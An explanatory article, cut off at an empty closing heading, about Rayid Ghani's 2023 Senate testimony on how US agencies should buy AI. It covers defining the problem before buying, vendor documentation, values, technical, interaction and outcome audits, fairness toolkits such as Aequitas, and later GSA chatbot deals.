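# Rayid Ghani's 2023 Senate testimony on accountability in government AI procurement

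## What was the Senate hearing about, and why was Ghani there?

On 14 September 2023, the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a two-hour hearing, "Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement", on how federal agencies buy artificial intelligence. Procurement, which officials also call acquisition, is the process by which an agency decides what it needs, chooses a supplier, signs a contract and manages it. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first of five witnesses. He argued that agencies go wrong early in that process, when they decide what to buy and write down what they want from it, and that better purchasing would prevent many of the harms that are otherwise discovered once a system is running.

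The testimony exists in two versions. Ghani filed a prepared statement, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023), with footnotes and long lists of requirements. He then spoke for a few minutes and took questions, and the transcript is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's printed record, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). The two versions largely overlap, but the fourfold scheme of audits, for example, is only in the transcript.

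### How an agency buys software

Suppose an employment office wants to buy software that matches unemployed people with training courses, an example from Ghani's statement. The office finds the money and issues a request for proposals (RFP), which describes what it wants and invites vendors to bid. A panel of officials scores the vendors' proposals using only the criteria listed in the RFP, so it cannot consider anything the agency forgot to ask for. A contracting officer, who has the authority to sign and manage contracts for the government, then awards the contract. The agency checks the vendor's work against the contract, and when the term ends, it extends the contract, holds a new competition or stops using the software.

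The contracting officer has more influence over an AI system than the job title suggests. William Roberts, another witness, had run acquisition for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In written testimony, he explained that the contract determines who owns the data and the trained model, what counts as responsible use, and how easily the agency can end a failing project. Good companies stay away if the government insists on rights it does not need, but giving up the wrong rights leads to vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because leaving would be too costly or technically difficult. Vague terms on responsible use commit the vendor to nothing, while strict terms deter bidders. Roberts thought being too strict was perhaps the worse mistake.

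AI also fits poorly into the usual procurement sequence. Roberts compared ordinary federal buying to a relay race, in which budget staff pass the project to contracting staff and testers come in at the very end. Contracting officials take their maxim "poor planning equals poor contracting" to mean that nobody should publish a solicitation before knowing exactly how the project will go, but nobody knows that when a model has not yet been tried on the agency's data.

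Devaki Raj, co-founder of the computer-vision company CrowdAI, gave two examples. Starting in 2018, the company worked with the California Air National Guard to map wildfires from drones, and its first models did very well in the forests of northern California. The model needed retraining when a drone with a different sensor flew over a fire in a suburban area. Raj wrote that the company had put retraining into the contract in advance, because negotiating an extension in the middle of a disaster could have led to deaths. The second example was a tool for spotting drug traffickers' airstrips in South America. Raj told the senators that it found every airstrip but also flagged many dirt roads, which made it a poor tool for intelligence analysts. An agency that had asked only for a high detection rate would have had to accept it.

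Some AI reaches agencies by shorter routes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2026 that some agencies had awarded new contracts in search of AI, while in other cases companies brought their products to agencies that had no specific AI requirement. Under a strategy called OneGov, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, now also negotiates discounts directly with manufacturers for all agencies. One of its officials put the savings at $1.6 billion, including about $1.4 billion from limited-time AI offers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. The savings may well be worth having, but a cheap tool already on offer makes it easier to skip scoping, the work of defining the problem, the goals and the people affected before deciding whether to buy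 AI. Ghani thought agencies already neglected that stage.

### The hearing

Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee and had called two hearings on AI earlier that year. The first, *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* (2023), was in March, and the second, in May, covered the government's own use of AI. The third covered purchasing because, according to *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (Peters, 2023), over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors. Peters gave no source for the figure and did not say what counted as a tool.

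Peters also hoped to influence private industry, which had no standard way to evaluate AI systems for risk or trustworthiness. He argued that federal purchasing rules could supply one, since vendors would apply the government's standards to the products they sell to everyone else. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, went further in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Li, 2023), writing that federal buying could set norms for AI sooner and more directly than any regulation Congress might pass.

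The argument is attractive but rather thinly supported. Peters named no vendor that had changed a commercial product to satisfy a federal contract. Raj's testimony gives some reason for doubt, because if each government mission needs a model retrained on government data, terms written for the federal version may never affect the commercial one. Roberts's warning about strict terms also raises doubt, since a company that declines to bid has no reason to change its products. But Roberts also reminded the senators that the federal government is the largest buyer in the world. A vendor would find it hard to ignore terms that every agency used.

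Each witness had a different main point. Ghani wanted agencies to define the problem and the values at stake before buying, and to make vendors prove that their systems addressed both. Li wanted vendors to disclose how their systems work and what risks they carry, and wanted more public money for AI research. Raj argued that AI is never a one-off purchase, so contracts must cover testing before and after the award, as well as retraining. Roberts asked for mandatory training for procurement staff, along with wider contracting powers. The fifth witness, the journalist Michael Shellenberger (2023), argued in *AI For The People* that internet users, rather than the government or large technology companies, should control the AI that filters what they see online. He discussed procurement only as one way to give users such filters.

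Much of the questioning was about Shellenberger's subject, the charge that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, devoted both his opening statement and a round of questions to it. Josh Hawley of Missouri used a whole turn on it and on the origins of COVID-19. Neither senator questioned any of the other four witnesses. The week before the hearing, a federal appeals court had held that officials probably violated the First Amendment, a ruling that the Supreme Court reversed in June 2024. Paul mentioned contracting mainly to doubt that it could keep secretive agencies in check. His press release after the hearing, *Dr. Paul Highlights Government Collusion with Social Media Platforms to Censor Americans*, contains nothing about how agencies should choose or manage a vendor.

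The split did not run neatly along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked some of the most practical questions of the morning, including who owns the intellectual property in an AI system the government has paid to adapt. He also asked the panel for a concise definition of "responsible use" of AI, and remarked on the long pause that followed. He opposed one of Peters's pending bills, which would have put a chief AI officer in every agency. He thought an official with that title would look for places to use AI, much as a screwdriver representative would look for screws.

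Ghani gave his fullest answers near the end of the hearing, after Peters returned from another committee's hearing and asked what was missing from AI contracts and how the government should audit the systems it buys.

### Ghani's background

Peters introduced Ghani as the head of Carnegie Mellon's Data Science and Public Policy group and its Data Science for Social Good program. The footnotes to the prepared statement are better evidence of Ghani's expertise. There, Ghani cites work that applied machine learning to four public problems: finding children at risk of lead poisoning, finding students unlikely to graduate on time, keeping people who need mental health services from returning to jail, and spotting police officers at risk of misconduct or other harmful incidents with the public. The models in such projects identify people at high risk, but even a good prediction helps nobody unless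 a nurse, teacher, caseworker or police supervisor acts on it effectively. Ghani described spending much of the previous decade working with federal, state and local governments on such systems, and the testimony seems to draw on experience of how agencies buy them.

Congress had heard from Ghani before. The House Financial Services Committee (2020) listed Ghani among five witnesses for its 12 February 2020 hearing on AI bias in financial services. Ghani's position was largely formed by then. *Equitable Algorithms* (Ghani, 2020) used the same lending example as the 2023 testimony, set out the same five steps for building a system in nearly the same words, and asked for requirements in RFPs, continuing audits and standards for when a system should expire. In 2020, though, Ghani's first priority was to extend the powers of existing regulators and procurement came third, whereas the whole argument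 in 2023 was about procurement.

### The law on the day

Congress had already legislated on AI purchasing twice in the last three months of 2022, both times assigning the work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, draws up the president's budget and oversees how agencies spend money, run their technology and buy things. It does much of this oversight through memoranda, which are instructions that federal agencies must follow. A memorandum doesn't bind a vendor, however, until a contracting officer writes its requirements into a contract.

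A later administration can also withdraw one. A January 2025 executive order, reprinted in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, gave OMB 60 days to revise two AI memoranda it had issued the year before. The two laws of 2022 matter here because a statute is harder to undo.

President Biden signed the first, Peters's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually known as the AI Training Act, on 17 October 2022. It gave OMB one year to provide a training program for civil servants who manage programs, plan and test systems, handle contracts and logistics, or estimate costs. The training had to cover how AI works, what it can do for the government, what risks it poses, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and how to reduce them. OMB must update the material at least every two years until the law lapses in 2032. The Defense Department is exempt.

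On the day of the hearing, OMB had about a month left to meet its deadline. Li said her Stanford institute had prepared a course for the General Services Administration under the Act, in partnership with OMB. Roberts thought the curriculum was too narrow because it would teach officials about the technology but not about the AI market or how to write an AI contract. Roberts also doubted that every official who makes purchases would have to take the course.

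The second law is the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill in December 2022. Section 7224(d)(1) gave OMB one year to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that federal contracts for AI do four things:

- align with the guidance on AI that an earlier law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, had told OMB to issue to agencies;
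- address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- address who owns the data that a contractor handles for the government, and how to keep it secure;
- include ways of securing the training data, the algorithms and the other parts of the system against misuse, tampering and breakdown.

The intelligence agencies are exempt, and so are common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors. OMB must revise its approach at least every two years. The subsection expires in December 2027.

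When Ghani told the senators that common procurement requirements for AI did not exist, OMB was already legally required to produce something close to them within three months. It missed that deadline. OMB did not release its memorandum on agencies' use of AI until March 2024, along with its *Request for Information* (2024), which asked for public comment on responsible procurement. By then a presidential order had set a new deadline for the same "initial means", 180 days after the memorandum. OMB supplied it in September 2024. Under the next administration, OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* replaced that document in April 2025 and cited the same section of the same Act.

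The section mostly concerns protecting data, rights, and the system itself. A catch-all clause lets OMB add other concerns about the appropriate use of AI, and the guidance with which contracts must align could go further still. But Congress's own list doesn't require an agency to define its problem before buying a system, or to find out afterwards what the system did for the people it affected.

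## What did Ghani want agencies to demand when they buy AI?

Ghani began with defining the problem, a step missing from Congress's list. In the prepared statement, he wrote that organizations too often try to buy "AI" before they know what they want to fix, whether AI belongs in the solution, or what the people affected think. The employment office, for example, should base its requirements mainly on its program's goals, such as getting people back to work.

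Skipping this step matters because an AI system optimizes for whatever its developers tell it to. Developers make hundreds of design choices that determine how the system behaves, and Ghani did not think algorithms were inherently biased or unbiased. If the agency hasn't said what it wants, the developers have to choose for it and end up making public policy by default. Ghani worried in particular about systems that optimize for efficiency alone, which may leave behind the people who are hardest or most expensive to help. He wanted the buyer to define the goals and values during procurement, and the vendor to provide evidence that the system served them.

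### The price of a mistake

Ghani's main example was a system that recommends lending decisions. It can wrongly flag someone as unlikely to repay, or wrongly predict that they will. Before developers build it, somebody has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, and whether the answer depends on the applicant's gender, race, income or education. Developers need that decision expressed as a number, whereas loan officers have always made such judgments without spelling them out, and differ a good deal in how they make them.

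Ghani gave no figures, but a lending example shows how much they matter. Suppose a lender considers a default five times as costly as turning away a good borrower. If an applicant's probability of defaulting is p, lending has an expected cost of 5p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the lender should refuse whenever p is above one in six, or about 17 percent. If a default is only twice as costly, the cut-off rises to one in three. An applicant with a 25 percent chance of defaulting would therefore be refused in the first case but get the loan in the second, although the model's prediction is the same.

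Now suppose the lender keeps the five-to-one ratio but decides that wrongly refusing a low-income applicant is twice as bad as wrongly refusing anyone else. The cut-off for low-income applicants becomes two in seven, about 29 percent, while the cut-off for everyone else stays at 17 percent. Some people will find that fair and others will find it outrageous, and developers can't settle the disagreement with technical skill. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so separate cut-offs for those groups would risk a lawsuit. Ghani did not discuss such legal limits.

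Ghani said that developers, policymakers and the affected community should all take part in the choice, but he gave no rule for settling disagreements among them. At the hearing, he asked who decides when a service must trade improving people's lives against saving money, and said only that the answer would depend on the particular use.

### Five steps and four recommendations

Ghani wanted the procurement process to hold vendors to account at each of five steps:

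1. Define the goals of the system, including the social outcomes and values it should serve, with the people who have a stake in it.
2. Translate the goals into technical requirements. In the lending example, a wish not to turn away good borrowers becomes a ratio between two costs.
3. Build the system, and document the design choices with evidence that they serve the goals.
4. Run a trial before deployment to confirm that the system achieves the intended outcomes.
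5. Keep monitoring it throughout its life, including the human decisions that follow from its output.

His four recommendations were meant to enable agencies to make these demands. Agencies should buy AI for specific uses, because a system that does good in one setting may do harm in another. They should work from common requirements and templates. They should involve the affected communities from the beginning, early enough to influence the RFP as well as the design. And procurement teams should get training, better processes and tools, including software that helps them write RFPs, find problems in them and analyze the bids.

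Ghani also wanted each RFP to include an initial project phase in which developers, the officials who will use the system and the community work out its values and goals. This is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if that phase comes after the award, the agency has picked a vendor before settling what it wants, and the vendor then helps write the standard for judging its own work. Still, an exploratory phase is a sensible answer to Roberts's complaint about officials who want everything planned in advance. An agency could probably get most of the benefit by fixing its goals in the RFP and leaving finer trade-offs, such as the cost ratio, until later.

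### What vendors would have to document

Under the common template, every vendor would explain how it built the system, what it designed the system to optimize, what tests it ran, what risks remain and how it plans to deal with them. The vendor would also report how long trials lasted and whether the system became more or less effective over time, and supply a plan for improving it after delivery.

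In his template, Ghani also asks which types of people the system works for and which it fails. An overall accuracy figure can hide the answer. If a model is right about 95 percent of the time for a group making up four-fifths of applicants, and 70 percent of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 90 percent, which looks fine in a proposal. An agency can't find the gap unless it knows who belongs to which group, so the template covers plans for collecting data on race, gender or income where the agency lacks it. Ghani did not weigh the resulting loss of privacy. People may well hesitate to hand over more personal data so that an agency can check itself for bias.

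Ghani also wanted agencies to demand a way to compare the system with the human decisions it would support or replace. Without that comparison, an agency could buy a highly accurate model that adds nothing to what experienced caseworkers already know, or reject an obviously flawed one that would still improve on the current process.

### Contract traps and expiry dates

Six of the seven contract pitfalls on Ghani's list make it harder to change a system or leave its vendor. Agencies lock themselves into long contracts they don't need. They buy systems that can't take in new data, can't export data for analysis elsewhere, don't work with other government systems, or can't adapt when the agency's needs change. They discover late that expanding or customizing the system costs extra. In the seventh pitfall, agencies fixate on trivial software measures, such as the share of time a system is running,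 rather than on whether it is effective or fair.

Ghani also proposed standards for when a system should "expire", with a process for renewing it. He gave the idea a single line and did not say how long a system should last or who would decide. An expiry rule would require somebody to make the case for keeping a system, whereas software now tends to stay in use until somebody makes the case for removing it. Raj's wildfire model is an example of why old test results shouldn't count forever. But the threat of expiry only works if the agency can stop using the system, and an agency that can't get its data out has little choice but to renew.

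### What can agencies standardize?

Ghani acknowledged in writing that common templates might seem to contradict buying AI for specific uses. He answered that the use determines the values, goals and evaluation criteria, while the template supplies the questions for checking whether a system meets them.

Peters asked at the hearing whether requirements could be the same across agencies. According to the committee's transcript, Ghani called it "an 80-20 thing". As a rule of thumb, about 80 percent could be standard: how the vendor built and validated the system, whom it works for, and whether data can move in and out. The other 20 percent, the specific values, had to come from people who understood the policy and the service. Raj was more cautious and warned that standards written without reference to specific uses would not fit agencies' needs.

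### Disclosure, recourse and training

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the private insurers that provide public health coverage through Medicare Advantage were using AI to decide what to cover. He asked whether companies should be legally required to disclose when a person is dealing with AI or when AI contributes to a decision about them.

"Absolutely," Ghani said, but he thought disclosure was not enough. People may be talking to a human who is relying on an AI system, and they most need recourse, a way to challenge or change the outcome. He compared this to adverse action notices in lending. As he described them, a bank that refuses a loan must say why, let the applicant change whatever counted against them, and then grant the loan. His description goes further than the law, which entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons but does not require the bank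 to approve a second application.

Ghani called procurement "the perfect vehicle" for extending this kind of protection to AI, but the comparison with lending doesn't quite support him. Adverse action notices exist because Congress regulated lenders, and no agency buys a private bank's credit model. Medicare Advantage insurers also choose their own software, although the government could put conditions in its contracts with them. Procurement terms can secure recourse for people affected by an agency's own system, but securing it for people turned down by a bank requires regulation.

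Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, asked how to give federal staff the skills to buy and build AI. Ghani described a choice between a central team of specialists and training people inside each agency, and said that training within agencies was what had worked. He argued that staff have to adapt AI to particular programs, unlike Microsoft Office, and that a central team would need to learn every program in government. He wanted to add AI to the training that departments already give. Such courses are expensive and hard to expand because they need real problems, real data and experts on hand. Under Ghani's written plan, universities would help first and agencies would build up their own expertise later. He had helped create courses of this kind at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, which gave him knowledge of the subject but also some stake in the answer.

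### Does the government have leverage when it buys?

The experience of American cities suggests that agencies often have no moment of purchase at which to make these demands. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Several of the researchers, including Johnson, were at Carnegie Mellon, Ghani's university.

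They concluded that AI most often reached cities outside the formal bidding process. Employees signed up for free online services and used government purchasing cards to buy tools priced below the threshold for competitive bidding. Universities, foundations and companies donated systems. Some cities "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. Vendors also quietly added AI features to software that a city already used, and six interviewees described struggling to turn them off. An RFP template has no effect in any of these cases. A free transcription tool can expose residents' private information as easily as an expensive one, although cities set price thresholds because they treat expensive purchases as the risky ones.

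The researchers interviewed people and did not count purchases, so the study doesn't show what share of AI arrived by each route. They found participants through personal contacts, large cities were overrepresented, and they did not interview vendors. "Most often" is therefore a judgment rather than a statistic. It is much harder to doubt that the routes exist and that they bypass the usual checks.

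Three interviewees said vendors in formal bidding had refused to break down accuracy by measures such as demographic group, a request very close to Ghani's question about whom a system fails. Other vendors claimed that basic information was proprietary. In one city with a mandatory AI review, an official refused to buy a system after the vendor made that claim about its model's performance. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and deals went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities had to sign a contract before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, so Ghani's trial before deployment would need a contract that the city could cancel at little cost.

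The interviews also suggest that the 20 percent Ghani could not standardize may take most of the work. Some cities had borrowed standard questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, but did not know how to interpret the answers. A privacy specialist wondered how anyone could tell whether a vendor's reported performance score was good. That depends on which kinds of error the agency will tolerate, and how much of each, which is a question about values.

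Federal agencies have far more buying power than a city, so vendors may be less willing to refuse them. But that power is only useful if an official who can reject a system sees it before people start using it. Three of the cities had set up AI reviews separate from formal procurement, and these reviews could also cover free and low-cost tools. Ghani's plan seems to need similar reviews.

### Chatbots for the whole government

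Ghani told the senators that agencies should buy AI for specific uses rather than "general purpose, one size fits all AI". Since August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) has arranged large-scale government purchases of general-purpose AI. GSA (2025) announced the first agreement on August 6, which gave each participating federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The announcement did not specify a problem that agencies would use it to solve. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the same product had previously cost $191 per user per year. GSA announced a $1 deal for Anthropic's Claude on August 12 and added xAI's Grok for 42 cents in September.

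By September 2026, GSA was crediting its AI agreements with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Both figures measure access rather than use.

GSA's defense is that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. That is reasonable up to a point. Agencies don't need to calculate how much harm errors could do before letting staff use a chatbot to tidy up their emails, and a cheap trial may be the best way to find out what a chatbot is good for. GSA also still endorses Ghani's principle on paper. Its *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI) advises agencies to define the specific problem first, although it lists the discounted chatbots above that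 advice.

Ghani's recommendation is hard to apply when a caseworker who has a chatbot for drafting letters starts using it to assess claims. The agency has bought nothing new, so there is no RFP or contract review. OpenAI also can't say whom ChatGPT fails in a benefits office if it doesn't know that anyone is using it there. The recommendation can still work, but only if agencies apply it to each consequential use instead of each purchase. They would then have to do the scoping and the trial themselves, after they have signed the contract and lost much of their leverage over the vendor.

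The GSA, which handles central purchasing, has introduced a version of the common template that Ghani wanted. Its standard clause became mandatory for new AI contracts on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, the clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and lets the government check language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Those values apply however an agency uses the model, whereas Ghani wanted the values to depend on the use. For example, even with a requirement for accuracy, a lender would still have to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

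GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform that gives agencies access to AI models. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, Bracken (2026) reported that a GSA official said the agency handles acquisition and testing so that other agencies can "turn the key" and start. This helps by saving agencies from repeating the same work. But a central team can't test whether a model helps a particular program unless it understands the program, which was Ghani's objection to central teams.

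The introductory prices are now giving way to charges based on use. OpenAI's new agreement halves the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Anthropic's cuts it by 40 percent. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, described agencies as struggling with a dependency on promotional pricing and cited analysts who find usage-based costs hard to predict. Ghani had listed hidden costs of scaling up as a pitfall. The new pricing may still do some good, because agencies that pay by the token have a reason to ask which uses are worth the money, while at $1 a year nobody had to justify any particular use of a chatbot.

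## What would be audited, and when?

After asking what was missing from AI contracts, Peters turned to audits. He said the committee had heard before that AI systems needed audits to account for "drift and unintended consequences". Drift is the change in a system's performance as the system or the world around it changes after testing. Peters asked how the government should audit its AI systems and whether agencies should plan for audits during procurement.

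According to the committee's transcript, Ghani answered "absolutely, yes" and announced three stages of audit. He finished by counting "four pieces", because the stage after deployment has two parts:

1. A values audit, while the agency is deciding what to ask for, checks whether the goals and trade-offs set for the system are the right ones.
2. A technical audit, during procurement, checks how the vendor built the system to serve those values.
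3. An interaction audit, once the system is in use, checks how its output changes the decisions of the people who use it.
4. An outcome audit checks what those decisions do to the people affected.

Ghani called the process continuous rather than "a one-off". He had explained in his opening remarks that both the system and the world around it would change.

The scheme has no separate audit for equity. The agency first sets equity as a value, and it comes up again in the question of whom the system works for and whom it fails. This order seems right, since nobody can measure equity before deciding what it means for a particular service.

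The prepared statement mentions auditing only once, in a list of things procurement teams need help to develop. It says the procurement process must determine how to evaluate "the correctness of the values", but gives no method.

### Measuring what is easy

As an example of a badly chosen measure, Ghani described early intervention systems he had worked on with police departments years earlier. These systems are meant to identify officers likely to use unjustified force so that supervisors can step in. In their RFPs, the departments asked whether the system stayed running and whether people could log in, but not whether police shootings fell. Ghani said agencies measure the mechanics because that is easy, and forget the hard part.

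Even a serious technical evaluation can leave that question unanswered. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which Ghani co-wrote, describes an early intervention system that a police department in a large US city began using in November 2017. The system flagged 10 to 15 percent more high-risk officers than the department's existing one and cut the false positive rate by 40 percent. But the paper has no result on shootings. The model predicted many kinds of "adverse" incidents, including ones as minor as discourtesy. Shootings are also rare enough in any one department that a proper outcome audit might take years.

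Raj's airstrip detector failed in another way, by raising false alarms over dirt roads. In *Written Testimony*, Raj explained that the tool looked for long, straight dirt paths cleared of vegetation. Many roads also fit that description, so a technical audit that tested the tool against that description could have passed it. Raj recommended examining individual results as well as overall scores. An analyst who looked through a few dozen flagged sites would probably have noticed the roads.

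### An invented job-training program

Ghani gave no figures for the employment office that matches people with training, so these are invented. The office has 200 training places and 300 people who need one, 150 in group A and 150 in group B. The system recommends 200 people, some of whom don't need the training. Counselors then decide whether to follow each recommendation.

| | Group A | Group B |
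|---|---|---|
| People who need a place | 150 | 150 |
| People the system picks | 130 | 70 |
| Picks who need a place | 105 | 60 |
| Share of those in need whom the system picks | 70% | 40% |
| Share of correct picks that counselors follow | 80% | 50% |
| People in need who get a place this way | 84 | 30 |
| Share of those in need who get a place this way | 56% | 20% |

The vendor can truthfully report that 165 of the 200 picks, or 82.5 percent, are correct. Breaking that figure down by group would add to the confusion, because 81 percent of the picks in group A are correct and 86 percent in group B. The system therefore looks slightly better for group B, even though it misses most of the people in that group who need help.

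A values audit should find this problem before the office buys anything, by checking whether the share of correct picks is the right goal. If the office cares only about not wasting places, the system does quite well. If it also wants people in need to have the same chance of being picked in either group, it has to make that a requirement. A technical audit can then test the system against that requirement and find the gap between 70 and 40 percent.

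The counselors widen the gap, so that a person in need in group A is 2.8 times as likely to get a place as one in group B, up from 1.75 times. No test of the model would reveal this, but an interaction audit would, by comparing recommendations with decisions. It wouldn't show that the counselors were wrong. They may know that many people in group B have no way of getting to the classes, in which case providing bus passes would help more than replacing the model.

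The outcome audit checks whether people find work. Suppose 60 percent of the 114 people in the table who get places have jobs six months later, but so do 55 percent of similar people who missed out. The training would then have made the difference for about six people. An office that looked only at its own trainees could reward a system for picking people who would have found work anyway.

Finding a fair comparison group takes planning. Since there aren't enough places for everyone in the training, the office could measure its effect by drawing lots among applicants whom the system scores about equally, then following both the winners and the losers. To measure the effect of the software, the office would need to compare its results with those of similar offices where counselors choose without it.

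### Ghani's research on fairness audits

Ghani had worked on auditing for years before the hearing. In May 2018, his group at the University of Chicago released Aequitas, a free toolkit for comparing a model's errors across groups. The user supplies the model's predictions and the true results, and the software divides each group's error rate by that of a reference group. The user decides how large a difference to tolerate. Under the common "80 percent rule", the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

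In the job-training example, the system misses 60 percent of the people in need in group B and 30 percent in group A. The ratio is 2, a clear failure. An auditor could instead compare the share of picks that are wrong, which is 14 percent in group B and 19 percent in group A. That ratio is 0.74, also a failure, but with the worse result in group A. Misses matter more for a training program, since an unnecessary offer does little harm, but wrong picks could matter more in a fraud investigation. Early users of Aequitas complained that they couldn't tell which measure suited their problem, so Saleiro and colleagues worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree" of questions, including whether the intervention will help or hurt people.

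They also tried the toolkit on a model that chose 150 people, from about 400,000 who had repeatedly been through the criminal justice system, for help staying out of it. Of the model's picks, 73 percent were correct, compared with 43 percent for the city's existing method. The model was more likely to overlook Black people than white people, as 5.6 percent of the Black people it left out and 3.5 percent of the white people turned out to be cases it should have caught. The paper reports that the city's method was even more biased, which shows why Ghani wanted systems compared with current practice. But the paper omits the detailed results for the city's method, and the team was auditing its own model.

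A fairness audit is more useful if the agency can fix the disparities it finds without making the model much less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested a simple repair in four settings: mental health outreach to people who had been in jail, housing inspections, school dropout and classroom crowdfunding. They gave each group its own cut-off score so that the model reached the same share of those in need in each group without increasing the total number of people selected. Before the repair, the models reached one group at a rate at least 50 percent higher than the other, and in the school setting the disparity was as large as 250 percent. The repair greatly reduced the disparities and changed the share of selections that were correct by no more than one percentage point.

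If the job-training office could do as well, its 165 correct picks would reach 55 percent of those in need in both groups. Rodolfa and colleagues suspected that the repair reduced accuracy so little because places were scarce, which left plenty of people with real needs just below the cut-off. In El Salvador, for example, they selected 10,000 students from about 300,000. But an office with places for two-thirds of the people who need them might have to give up more accuracy. The researchers also noted that fairness depends on how people act on predictions, which changing the cut-offs does not control.

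### What auditors found in practice

Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, does similar work to the office in Ghani's example. Its analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates, review the results and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, so an audit of the overall result would have found nothing wrong. For full-time jobs, though, 9 percent of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.9 percent of men. Women had no such disadvantage for part-time jobs.

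The audit could not establish what caused the gap. The vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking logic, which ruled out a proper technical audit. Analysts did not record the keywords they searched for or their reasons for rejecting people, so nobody could separate their influence from the platform's. Employers did not systematically report what happened after the shortlist, which makes even the reassuring hiring figures uncertain. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and differences in these may explain part of the gap.

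The Barcelona case strongly supports Ghani's view that agencies should plan audits during procurement, because an agency can't recover records that nobody kept. Records of staff decisions matter as much as the vendor's records. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register of government AI, draws on research suggesting that public-sector algorithms often shift discretion rather than remove it. In Barcelona, some of that discretion lay in an analyst's choice of search terms.

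The case also supports Ghani's point about repeating audits. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate effort to close it. Shortlisting rates fell for everyone over the same period, so the process may not have become fairer. Galdón-Clavell, whose organization Eticas conducts audits, recommends continuous monitoring on top of periodic audits. Eticas has an interest in that advice, but a single audit in either year would have given a misleading picture.

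Agencies that rely on vendors' own tests to save effort will often get very little. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The form includes questions about how a vendor measures performance and what the current results are. In 21 of the 39, the vendor gave no results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure. One vendor claimed 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor had tested its system on a public dataset, which would have let an agency compare products.

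The fact sheets were voluntary and mostly public, and vendors may well disclose more in a confidential negotiation. Some of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed treated the form as a chance to advertise. Their answers can still help an agency decide what to ask next, but a technical audit requires access to the system and data to test it with.

### Who decides what counts as responsible?

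Lankford's request for a concise definition of "responsible use" is awkward for anyone who proposes a values audit. Raj eventually answered that everyone should benefit equally from an AI system. In the job-training example, that could mean the same number of places for each group, the same chance for each person in need, or the same improvement in employment. Li gave the better reply, saying that responsibility means different things for a drug and a financial product, so the country should start from constitutional values and work out the details for each use, with regulators, companies, consumers and the public sector taking part. Lankford agreed that many people should contribute but still wanted clear values to build the rules on.

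Ghani did not answer that question, but his scheme needs no general definition, because an agency has to settle only what one system should do for one group of people. A values audit has no obvious pass mark. A technical auditor can compare a system with its requirements, but someone auditing the requirements can judge them only against the law, the agency's mission and the opinions of those affected. A values audit will therefore look more like a public consultation than a financial audit.

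Paul raised a more basic objection, asking how contracting and transparency could fix anything when the two parties could not agree on what the First Amendment forbids. He also doubted that Congress could control AI contracts at secretive bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which he said had refused to give him even unclassified documents. A few minutes later, Li agreed with him that government AI should reflect the Bill of Rights, and said agencies should apply such values at every step from data collection to deployment. Agreeing on those values doesn't settle the parties' disagreement, because people who support free speech still differ over whether officials may press a platform to remove a post.

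Paul was right about this, because an agency that wanted to monitor lawful speech could write that goal into its RFP and would presumably approve the system if it also carried out the values audit. Courts and Congress have to set the limits, and audits can then check whether a system stays within them. Paul did not reject oversight and contracting altogether, and told the hearing, "I think that is good." A written statement of a system's purpose would also give a court or a committee something to examine, provided the agency could not keep it secret.

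### Who audits, and what happens after a failure?

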